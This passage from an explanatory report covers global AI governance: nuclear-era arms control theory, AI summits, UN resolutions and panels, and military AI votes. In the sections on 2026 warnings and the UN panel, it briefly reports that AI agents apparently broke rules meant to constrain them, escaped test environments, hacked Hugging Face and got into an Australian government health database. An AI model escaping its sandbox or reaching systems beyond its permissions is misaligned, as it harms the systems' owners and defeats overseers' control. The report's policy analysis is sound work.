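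### How a danger becomes permanent

Rendall's article in the *European Journal of International Relations* starts from Sears's theory and asks why governments didn't correct their mistake once they had understood it. Part of his answer is the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new and easy to control, people disagree about whether it is dangerous. By the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances depend on it, and control has become difficult. In 1946 many politicians still saw the atomic bomb as a larger version of older bombs. By the time most people thought nuclear war could end civilisation, the superpowers had built their defence around deterrence.

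The other part of his answer is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse, and people tend to neglect rare disasters. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) collects the evidence for this. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%. Yet in 2022, with Russia fighting in Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's biggest problem. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they hadn't named nuclear war, they most often said it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

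If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, which Rendall thinks is closer to the truth than one in a million, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 4% over a four-year presidential term, 50% over 69 years and 63% over a century. Each president can therefore reasonably expect to leave office before a war happens.

Self-interest can also lead people to keep nuclear weapons that endanger everyone. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of deterrence to people now alive, *p* the yearly chance of nuclear war, *L* the loss that the living would suffer in such a war and *F* the further loss to later generations. People who count only their own losses will keep the weapons if *b* is greater than *pL*. With invented values of *b* = 2, *p* = 0.01, *L* = 100 and *F* = 1,000, the expected yearly loss to the living is 1, which is less than the benefit, so they keep the weapons.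 Counting later generations raises the expected loss to 11, far more than the benefit. The next generation faces the same calculation and makes the same choice, so the risk continues until there is a war.

The claim that nuclear war must come eventually depends on the assumption that the yearly risk never falls very far. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth every year, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. Rendall accepts that something might solve the problem before a war happens, but thinks it would take radical changes in how states deal with each other. The argument therefore depends on whether governments keep reducing the risk, and their record since 1945 is mixed.

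The argument applies to AI only if the danger persists. Bostrom distinguishes a state risk, which lasts as long as the world stays in some condition, from a transition risk, which ends once the world has got through a change. Many people think of superintelligence as a transition risk, because they expect the worst to be over if the first such system does what people want. Rendall doubts this, because making AI safe may take a long series of partial repairs, and a system that is safe today may not stay safe. If he is right, each new model might add only a small risk and bring a large profit, so no single release would stand out as the one to refuse.

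### Framing or verification?

Realists, who explain world politics by states' competition for power and security, can explain the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan without mentioning framing. The bomb was the most powerful weapon in history, and Stalin's police state could have hidden a factory from almost any inspector. A government that disarmed on trust might have lost everything. On this view, the plan would have failed however Baruch had framed it.

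Later agreements give a partial test of this view.

| Proposal | Value to the great powers of what they would give up | Could others detect cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Very high | Only with access to the whole country | No agreement |
| Ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, 1963 | Moderate, since they could still test underground | Mostly, from a distance | Agreement |
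| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | None, since they kept their own bombs | Partly, through inspections in other states | Agreement, now almost universal |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low, in American eyes | Hardly at all | Agreement, and Soviet cheating |
| Limits on missile defence, 1972 | Uncertain, for systems that might not work | Largely, by satellite | Agreement, until the United States withdrew in 2002 |

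The test ban is the realists' strongest example. American and Soviet negotiators had wanted to ban all tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections it would take to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they left underground tests out. But the biological convention shows that great powers will sign a treaty without verification if they see little value in the weapon. Agreement seems to depend on how much a state could gain by cheating undetected. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) adds that during the Cold War governments shared technology to make accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons less likely. Sharing it required no inspectors, because a rival that misused a safety device would mainly harm itself.

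Sears's theory can accommodate most of this. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, and their changed beliefs plausibly helped. Belfield suggests that Sears might also have counted the limits on missile defence as an example of great-power consensus. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the theory less clearly. Most states accepted it as a safeguard for the whole world, and many gave up the bomb partly in return for civil nuclear technology under inspection. But it also kept the bomb out of German and Japanese hands, which suited Moscow and Washington for ordinary national reasons. Because the treaty served both humanity's interest and the great powers' own, its adoption can't show which interest produced it.

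The Acheson–Lilienthal report is a problem for realists because it was designed to solve the problem of detection, yet neither side would accept the loss of control that its solution required. Rendall likewise argues that disarmament in general would be feasible under an international government strong enough to enforce it, so the real obstacle is that states value sovereignty more than disarmament. He also asks why states that supposedly seek security tolerate an arrangement that must one day destroy them. Realists can answer that a government has to survive this decade before it can worry about the next century, but this concedes much of the lock-in argument.

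### What three cases can show

Sears's detailed evidence is a few episodes from recent history, two of which involve the same pair of rivals. All three of his conditions favoured failure in 1946 and success in 1972, so comparing those years doesn't show which condition mattered. A case with mixed conditions, such as a cautious leader facing a rising rival, would be more useful. Using leaders' beliefs as an explanation also risks circularity, because historians often infer what a leader feared from what that leader did. The AI case is still unfolding, and counting it as a failure assumes that the great powers won't agree later.

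Other scholars explain the same failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, which covers the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, attributes them to the system of sovereign states. Policy makers in that system tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent features of the world instead of emergencies to be ended. Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear weapons have become part of how their owners see themselves, so giving them up threatens a state's identity even if it would make the state safer. His argument fits long-standing nuclear powers better than it fits 1946, when the bomb was less than a year old and no country had had time to build an identity around it.

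There is also an objection to the remedy. Hobson and Corry (2023) observe in *Existential security* that Sears took a largely favourable view of security, both as something people could attain and as a way to get politicians to take grave risks seriously. But Wæver's worry about state power applies even more strongly here, since a threat to all humanity could justify almost anything. Sears recognised this problem himself, and Belfield quotes him asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" Soviet officials, for example, saw the Baruch Plan's appeal on behalf of the human race as a way to preserve an American monopoly.

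### After the warnings of 2026

Under either theory, frightening incidents alone are not enough to make great powers treat a technology as a danger to everyone. On Sears's account, incidents would have to change leaders' beliefs more than they increase the fear of a rival. Rendall and colleagues say there is already evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them. They cite investigations of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on an incident in July. Calls for a slowdown followed, but Trump played them down in September. *The New York Times* reported him as saying that a smart president was all it took to rein in AI. More than twenty governments asked for binding safety rules that month, but none of Sears's three great powers was among them.

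Officials can also see a shared danger as a national one. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026 affect users everywhere, but American intelligence officials reportedly worried about Chinese theft. Rendall's work suggests that warnings can lose their force when no disaster follows them. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, NASA officials had grown steadily less worried about small flaws because earlier flights had returned safely. AI incidents that end without serious harm could have the same effect on governments.

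National interest can also be a reason for states to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), share the worry that a country falling behind might attack the leader, and say the United States can recognise this danger without giving up its national interests. Lewis-Jones thinks efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states come to see them as part of their own security. If so, Sears separated national security and the security of humanity too sharply, and fear of a rival might sometimes lead to an agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think governments could likewise share methods for keeping AI under control, because no state gains if its rival loses control. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on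 AI, which they could at least use to share such information.

Sears's theory would be hard to defend if the United States and China accepted a binding limit on their most powerful AI systems while still unsure which of them was ahead. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states would be much less surprising, because the two powers would give up little and keep their lead, as the nuclear states did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

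An agreement to limit AI would be easiest to verify early, when governments are least convinced that they need one. Training the most advanced models now takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors far less to look for.

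## What have the UN and the AI summits agreed on civilian AI, and who stayed out?

Governments had agreed on principles for civilian AI before the first AI summit. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted one on AI ethics in 2021. Since 2023 most of the broader texts have come from AI summits and the UN General Assembly. The host government of a summit chooses the guests, who then decide whether to sign a declaration, while all 193 UN member states can vote in the General Assembly. Neither forum has created a legal duty, yet since 2025 the United States has refused several texts that would have required very little of it.

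### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration along with the EU. Russia did not take part. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI, a danger to people everywhere (quoted in Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). But they promised only to study the risks together and to meet again.

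South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that named innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement committing them to work out when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. No other summit text gave governments such a specific task. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

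At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about sixty governments and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the United States did not sign. Britain also refused, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security well enough.

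A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The United States then still signed the leaders' declaration, which consisted largely of voluntary initiatives, as did China and more than eighty other countries. The growth from 28 countries to more than eighty is weak evidence that the texts were persuasive, because each host drew up its own guest list.

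Natorski finds that multilateral texts on AI repeat three ideas: the technology opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. The third helps governments with opposed policies sign the same text, since one can stress the opportunities and another the risks. He also finds that companies and campaigners take part in many multilateral meetings on AI, but states set the agenda, negotiate the wording and control the follow-up.

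### Two resolutions by consensus

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and 123 countries co-sponsored the text, including China, according to the British newspaper Morning Star. The resolution encouraged governments to make AI safe and trustworthy, and called on them not to use systems that could not comply with human rights law.

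On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries to build AI capacity. *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that 140 countries backed the resolution and that it stressed equality and mutual benefit. The Biden administration supported it. Like the earlier US resolution, it passed without a vote and excluded military uses. Each sponsor could accept the other's preferred principle because neither text limited what a leading country could build.

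In September 2024 governments agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The UN General Assembly then spent almost a year deciding what the panel and the dialogue could do.

### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

On 26 August 2025, members of the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may come from the same country. Each year they write one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may add thematic briefs. They analyse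 existing research, and the resolution gives them no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners discuss safety, human rights, open-source models and help for developing countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, then write a summary in their own name. The co-chairs of the second meeting must hold consultations so that governments can agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Both bodies depend on the UN's existing resources and on donations.

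Neither body may deal with AI "for military purposes", a phrase the resolution does not define. The same model can have both military and civilian uses, so a government that wants to keep a subject off the agenda can point to its military uses.

Over successive drafts, negotiators narrowed the scientific panel's task and expanded the Dialogue's. In a starting paper from the United Nations (2025), dated February, the panel was to produce regular assessments of AI's "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks". By June, in a later draft from the United Nations (2025), its output was one non-prescriptive report a year, and the word "capabilities" had been dropped. In the last round, negotiators added a clause on common understandings to the Dialogue's terms. This was the most significant change from the previous version, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel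 and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

### The vote of February 2026

The United States let the resolution through in August, but six months later it asked for a recorded vote on the forty people the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had proposed for the panel. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

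The UN's own account, UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), reports that the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". AP also quoted her saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

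The American argument has force, because Americans can vote out a government that regulates AI badly but not the General Assembly, where states that censor their citizens have the same vote as states that don't. Most members would also lose little from a rule that slowed the leading developers. Advisory bodies can also lead to treaties. Governments set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988, and four years later they signed a climate treaty that drew on its first report. Some participants in the Dialogue want a similar progression for AI. Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from a civil society coalition, asks for agreed "red lines" on unacceptable uses of AI as a foundation for regulation.

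Like the US, Ukraine worried about political influence. It abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian state institutions. But the panel also has two American members, and the UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call. The panel cannot make recommendations, so the objection to "regulation" fits it poorly. Kratsios's general position, that governments should build their own expertise and share good practice, is compatible with an annual summary of research.

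By citing strategic competition, the American delegate turned the framing that justifies export controls into a reason not to accept a scientific panel.

### The case for a seat

Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, Uruguay's delegate regretted that anyone had called a vote. The bloc holds that AI can improve schools, hospitals and public services only if developing countries help shape the rules. Iraq had made the same case for the bloc in August 2025, stressing sovereignty and equity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

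The argument for broad participation is that many countries have little say in the current rules. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. People in those countries use systems that foreign companies trained mostly on foreign data and tested against foreign standards. Their governments lack the EU's market power and cannot threaten to withhold chips. A forum where each state has one vote is the only place where they can question the United States or China as formal equals. The larger powers also need their cooperation, because a harmful model can cause damage from any country with an internet connection, and rules on reporting incidents would work better if officials everywhere understood and accepted them.

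Equal standing does not guarantee equal influence, because a small delegation may have nobody who can assess a technical claim. Demanding inclusion is also different from demanding restraint, since a programme that gives poorer countries computing power and training would leave the leading powers free to build what they like.

### Geneva, July 2026

More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the first Dialogue, according to a UN account carried by IT-Online, a South African news site. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. The governments' ranking fits the Group of 77's position, since most UN members are developing countries, but governments that put capacity-building first may still care about safety. The submissions were also voluntary, so they are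 not a representative sample of world opinion.

The submissions differed widely on what would count as success. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted delegates to recognise common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from environmental law under which all countries share a duty but richer ones must do more. CCIA (2026), an American association of technology companies, wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments.

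The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part at working level. A White House adviser spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

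The panel presented its first report there. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, warned that by the time evidence of harm is clear, it may be too late to act. They reported that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel therefore did assess capabilities, although its mandate no longer mentioned them. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

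The Dialogue's co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI has great promise if governments weigh its risks, and the second is that countries differ widely in computing power and skills. The third is that governments should protect human rights, especially children's, throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a distinctive place to work together. Few governments would dispute the first three, but the United States disputes the conclusion that usually follows from the fourth.

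*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get past the "lowest common denominator". In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants thought the forum a real opening for developing countries, while others found the exchanges abstract. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, campaign groups called the forum a welcome beginning but asked for a more inclusive second meeting with more attention to rights.

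The panel may prove more useful than the meeting. In September it published a brief on how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face. The brief gave every government the same account of the incident within about two months, and the panel didn't need a vote to publish it.

### At the Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's opening debate that month, up from 5 four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the day after Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI. The same day, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics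 database.

Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to constrain it with "new global governance structures". He said the government's main duty was to ensure that "superintelligence" benefited American citizens and protected their liberty. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly and for pressing other countries not to use Chinese technology. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he called AI a shared asset for all humanity that should not become a game for the rich. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border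 cooperation.

Kratsios, like Trump the day before, presented foreign supervision as the danger, while Fu warned of an American monopoly. As long as the United States blocks global rules, China can praise them without having to show which ones it would obey. Still, China's proposals were closer than the American position to those of Britain and France, which both asked for international action.

The company heads went further than the American government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of "a risk to humanity as a whole" and proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and for fast reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted governments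 to agree first on what counts as an incident. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can adopt decisions that bind all UN members, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them. The members had met to hear briefings, so none had to say how it would vote on a rule.

### Russia's draft

Russia supported the panel in February. In November it presented the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, with its own draft resolution on supporting the panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. There were 47 abstentions according to the UN's press release, as cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), and 42 according to Russian reports. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

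Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft resolution on AI. Brazil, India and China voted for it, as 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports. Its thirteen points affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI, warn against monopoly by a few companies and states, and call for wider access for developing countries. Like the earlier texts, it leaves out military uses. Russia and the United States both voted against a separate resolution on those uses in 2025.

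Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries were using tricks to delay important decisions, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* presents the vote as Western resistance to sharing technology. The opponents gave other reasons. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence the review of UN digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said that their objections were mainly procedural.

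The EU's explanation is credible, because its members had all supported the panel and had no obvious reason to oppose a text supporting it. Resentment of the sponsor, which was still at war with Ukraine, may also have mattered. Some governments outside the West had doubts too. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

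### Do the great powers sign only what costs them nothing?

| Text | What it involved for governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Joint study of risks, more meetings | Signed | Signed |
| American resolution, March 2024 | Encouragement of safe and trustworthy AI | Led | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Work on defining severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
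| Chinese resolution, July 2024 | Encouragement to help developing countries | Supported | Led |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Cooperation on inclusive AI | Refused | Signed |
| Terms of the panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | An advisory report and a yearly meeting | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | Nothing further | Voted against | Voted in favour |
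| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary initiatives | Signed | Signed |
| Russian draft, November 2026 | Support for the UN's role and wider access | Voted against | Voted in favour |

China's absence from the Seoul statement is consistent with great powers supporting only undemanding texts, but the American refusals are not. In February 2026 the United States voted against a list of scientists, which required nothing of it, and less than two weeks later signed the New Delhi declaration. The main difference is that the list set a new UN body to work and the declaration did not. This suggests that the Trump administration gives more weight to who gains authority than to what a text requires.

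A change of president explains much of the rest, because Biden's government supported every text in the table from before the change. But neither explanation fits August 2025 well, when the American delegation let the AI resolution pass. The delegation was clearly ready to stand alone, since that same morning it demanded a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that four weeks later Kratsios rejected all efforts at "centralized control and global governance of AI".

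An undemanding text therefore does not guarantee great-power support. It is harder to say whether a demanding text would rule that support out, because nobody has offered the United States and China one on civilian AI. Before a vote, negotiators tend to remove whatever a powerful state would reject, as they did when they narrowed the panel's mandate. The nearest comparison is a binding convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation. The Biden administration signed it in 2024, but among like-minded states and with broad exemptions for national security. A government may accept stricter terms among partners it trusts than in a broad agreement that includes its rivals.

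Drafters still want the largest powers to join because the other 191 governments, acting without the United States and China, would govern only a small part of the hardware behind the most powerful models. The UN panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments rated a text's strictness from 0 to 10, and that the United States would accept nothing above 1, China nothing above 3 and everyone else up to 6. A consensus text could reach only 1 but would cover all of that computing power. A text at 3 would lose the United States and cover 25%, and a text at 6 would also lose China and cover 10%. Computing power is a crude measure of what a rule can reach, because an American company that sells in Europe must obey European law there.

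The United States and China are also gathering supporters outside the UN. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, and in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. Others see technical standards as a way to get more substantive rules without a treaty, since companies may follow a voluntary standard to reach a market. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that officials at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, consider binding global rules out of reach for now. A state-backed Chinese academy is leading much of the agency's work on how to test AI models. Whoever writes these tests influences what counts as safe, and this work gets far less publicity than a UN vote.

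The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek common understandings, which the first meeting was not required to produce. The resolution does not say what happens if one government refuses to agree.

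## What has been agreed on military AI and autonomous weapons?

The UN's resolutions on civilian AI leave out military uses, which governments discuss separately. They have written voluntary principles for armed forces at summits and voted in the General Assembly for further talks. In Geneva they are discussing limits on autonomous weapons under a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. By December 2026 more than a hundred governments wanted new law on these weapons, but none of these forums had produced any.

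### Summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as its partner. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including software that finds targets, plans supplies or advises commanders. Each has ended with a political declaration.

More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the 2023 "Call to Action". More than 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. Neither power endorsed the "Pathways to Action" at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed it on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM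 Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, gave the total as 40. The list of endorsing states in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45.

About two-thirds of the signatories on that list are European, and the only nuclear-armed states are Britain, France and Pakistan. Five EU members are missing: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that these four and Finland had begun to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing their defence needs and Russia's war on Ukraine. Governments that expect to fight Russia may not want even voluntary limits on their weapons, though Finland signed the A Coruña text, as did Ukraine, which was already fighting Russia.

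The text contains 20 principles. Signatories affirm that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. They are to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". An expert commission linked to the summits made five main recommendations in September 2025, and RSIS finds only two of them in the text. Negotiators left out a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to help countries that lack knowledge.

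RSIS thinks the omissions were predictable, because nuclear-armed states dislike conditions on their arsenals and governments are wary of paying for new bodies. But the Seoul text had included a non-binding call for human control over nuclear decisions, so the third summit's outcome was weaker on this point. That call may also have discouraged China from endorsing the Seoul text in 2024, though Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle with Biden two months later.

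Delegates gave several reasons for the fall in support. Some governments hesitated to sign joint texts while relations between the United States and its European allies were so uncertain. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the organisers, said others were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. In an exact prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary text would be useless, so the governments that signed evidently thought the principles put them at little disadvantage or were worth following anyway.

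RSIS rejects another explanation, that work at the UN had drawn governments away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. Kenya, one of the 45 signatories, is now due to host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, though RSIS doubted in February that there would be one.

### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the summit in The Hague and published the final version that November. Governments that endorse it undertake to check that AI weapons are legal, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their working life and train the people who use them. Governments should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The final version omits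 the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, many of them American allies, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration does not provide for inspections or penalties. Its supporters can answer that armies that fight together have practical reasons to adopt common standards, and that willing states can do this without waiting for hostile ones.

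The declaration has no expiry date, so an endorsement stands until a government withdraws it. But the Trump administration has not relied on the declaration when defending its record at the UN. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered that October, calls American practice the "global gold standard" for military AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote*, from the same session, cites American policies on autonomous weapons and welcomes talks on military AI outside the UN. Neither mentions the declaration, the obvious example of such talks. Three months later, the American delegation also declined to endorse the REAIM text, which was voluntary and negotiated outside the UN. The declaration therefore seems to have lost the active support of the government that wrote it.

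### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly deals with weapons in its First Committee, which includes every member state. The committee votes on draft resolutions in October and November, and the full Assembly usually votes on them in December. The 2025 results below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* and from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament group. The 2023 and 2026 results on autonomous weapons come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* (2026).

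| Subject and year | For–against–abstaining | Against | Among the abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 (Assembly) | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Belarus, Iran, Saudi Arabia |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 (Assembly) | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | China, India, Pakistan |
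| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 (committee) | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Israel, North Korea |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 (committee), 164–6–7 (Assembly) | In the Assembly: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | In the Assembly: China, Poland, Türkiye |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163–5–9 (committee) | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China, Iran, Saudi Arabia |

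In its resolution on military AI, the Assembly urged states to address the technology's opportunities and dangers and arranged a three-day discussion in Geneva. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). This time it joined Russia, Israel and Iran in asking for separate votes, some on single paragraphs. The Assembly held fourteen paragraph votes, none with more than four votes against.

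American diplomats said they changed their vote because the resolution risked opening the way to a "global governance regime" that would control a critical technology and American "warfighters", in violation of national sovereignty. They also argued that AI could reduce accidental harm in war by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield. The worry about a global regime has some basis, because many governments that vote for talks also say they want a treaty. But the resolution was not binding, and by voting against it the United States gave up a chance to shape the next step as part of the majority.

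Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear command systems, through which leaders receive warnings and send orders to nuclear forces. In it, the Assembly demanded that people keep "control and oversight" of those systems until states abolish nuclear weapons. Klare explains that false or corrupted data could cause an AI system to give bad advice, which could lead people to launch weapons in haste. All nine nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained, though the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These three may have withheld support because the resolution covers the whole command system and links human control to nuclear disarmament. In December 2026, 75 states that support abolishing nuclear weapons repeated the demand at a UN conference. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports that all nine nuclear-armed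 states stayed away.

Vote totals on autonomous weapons are weaker evidence of changing opinion than they seem. In 2025 the same text won 156 votes in committee and 164 in the Assembly a few weeks later, so the rise to 163 in committee in 2026 may be largely due to which delegates were present. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* describes the same effect in 2024, when five countries added their votes between the two stages. Changes in individual states' votes are better evidence of changing opinion. India voted against the text in 2023 but not in 2025, while the United States moved from support to opposition.

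### Three days in Geneva

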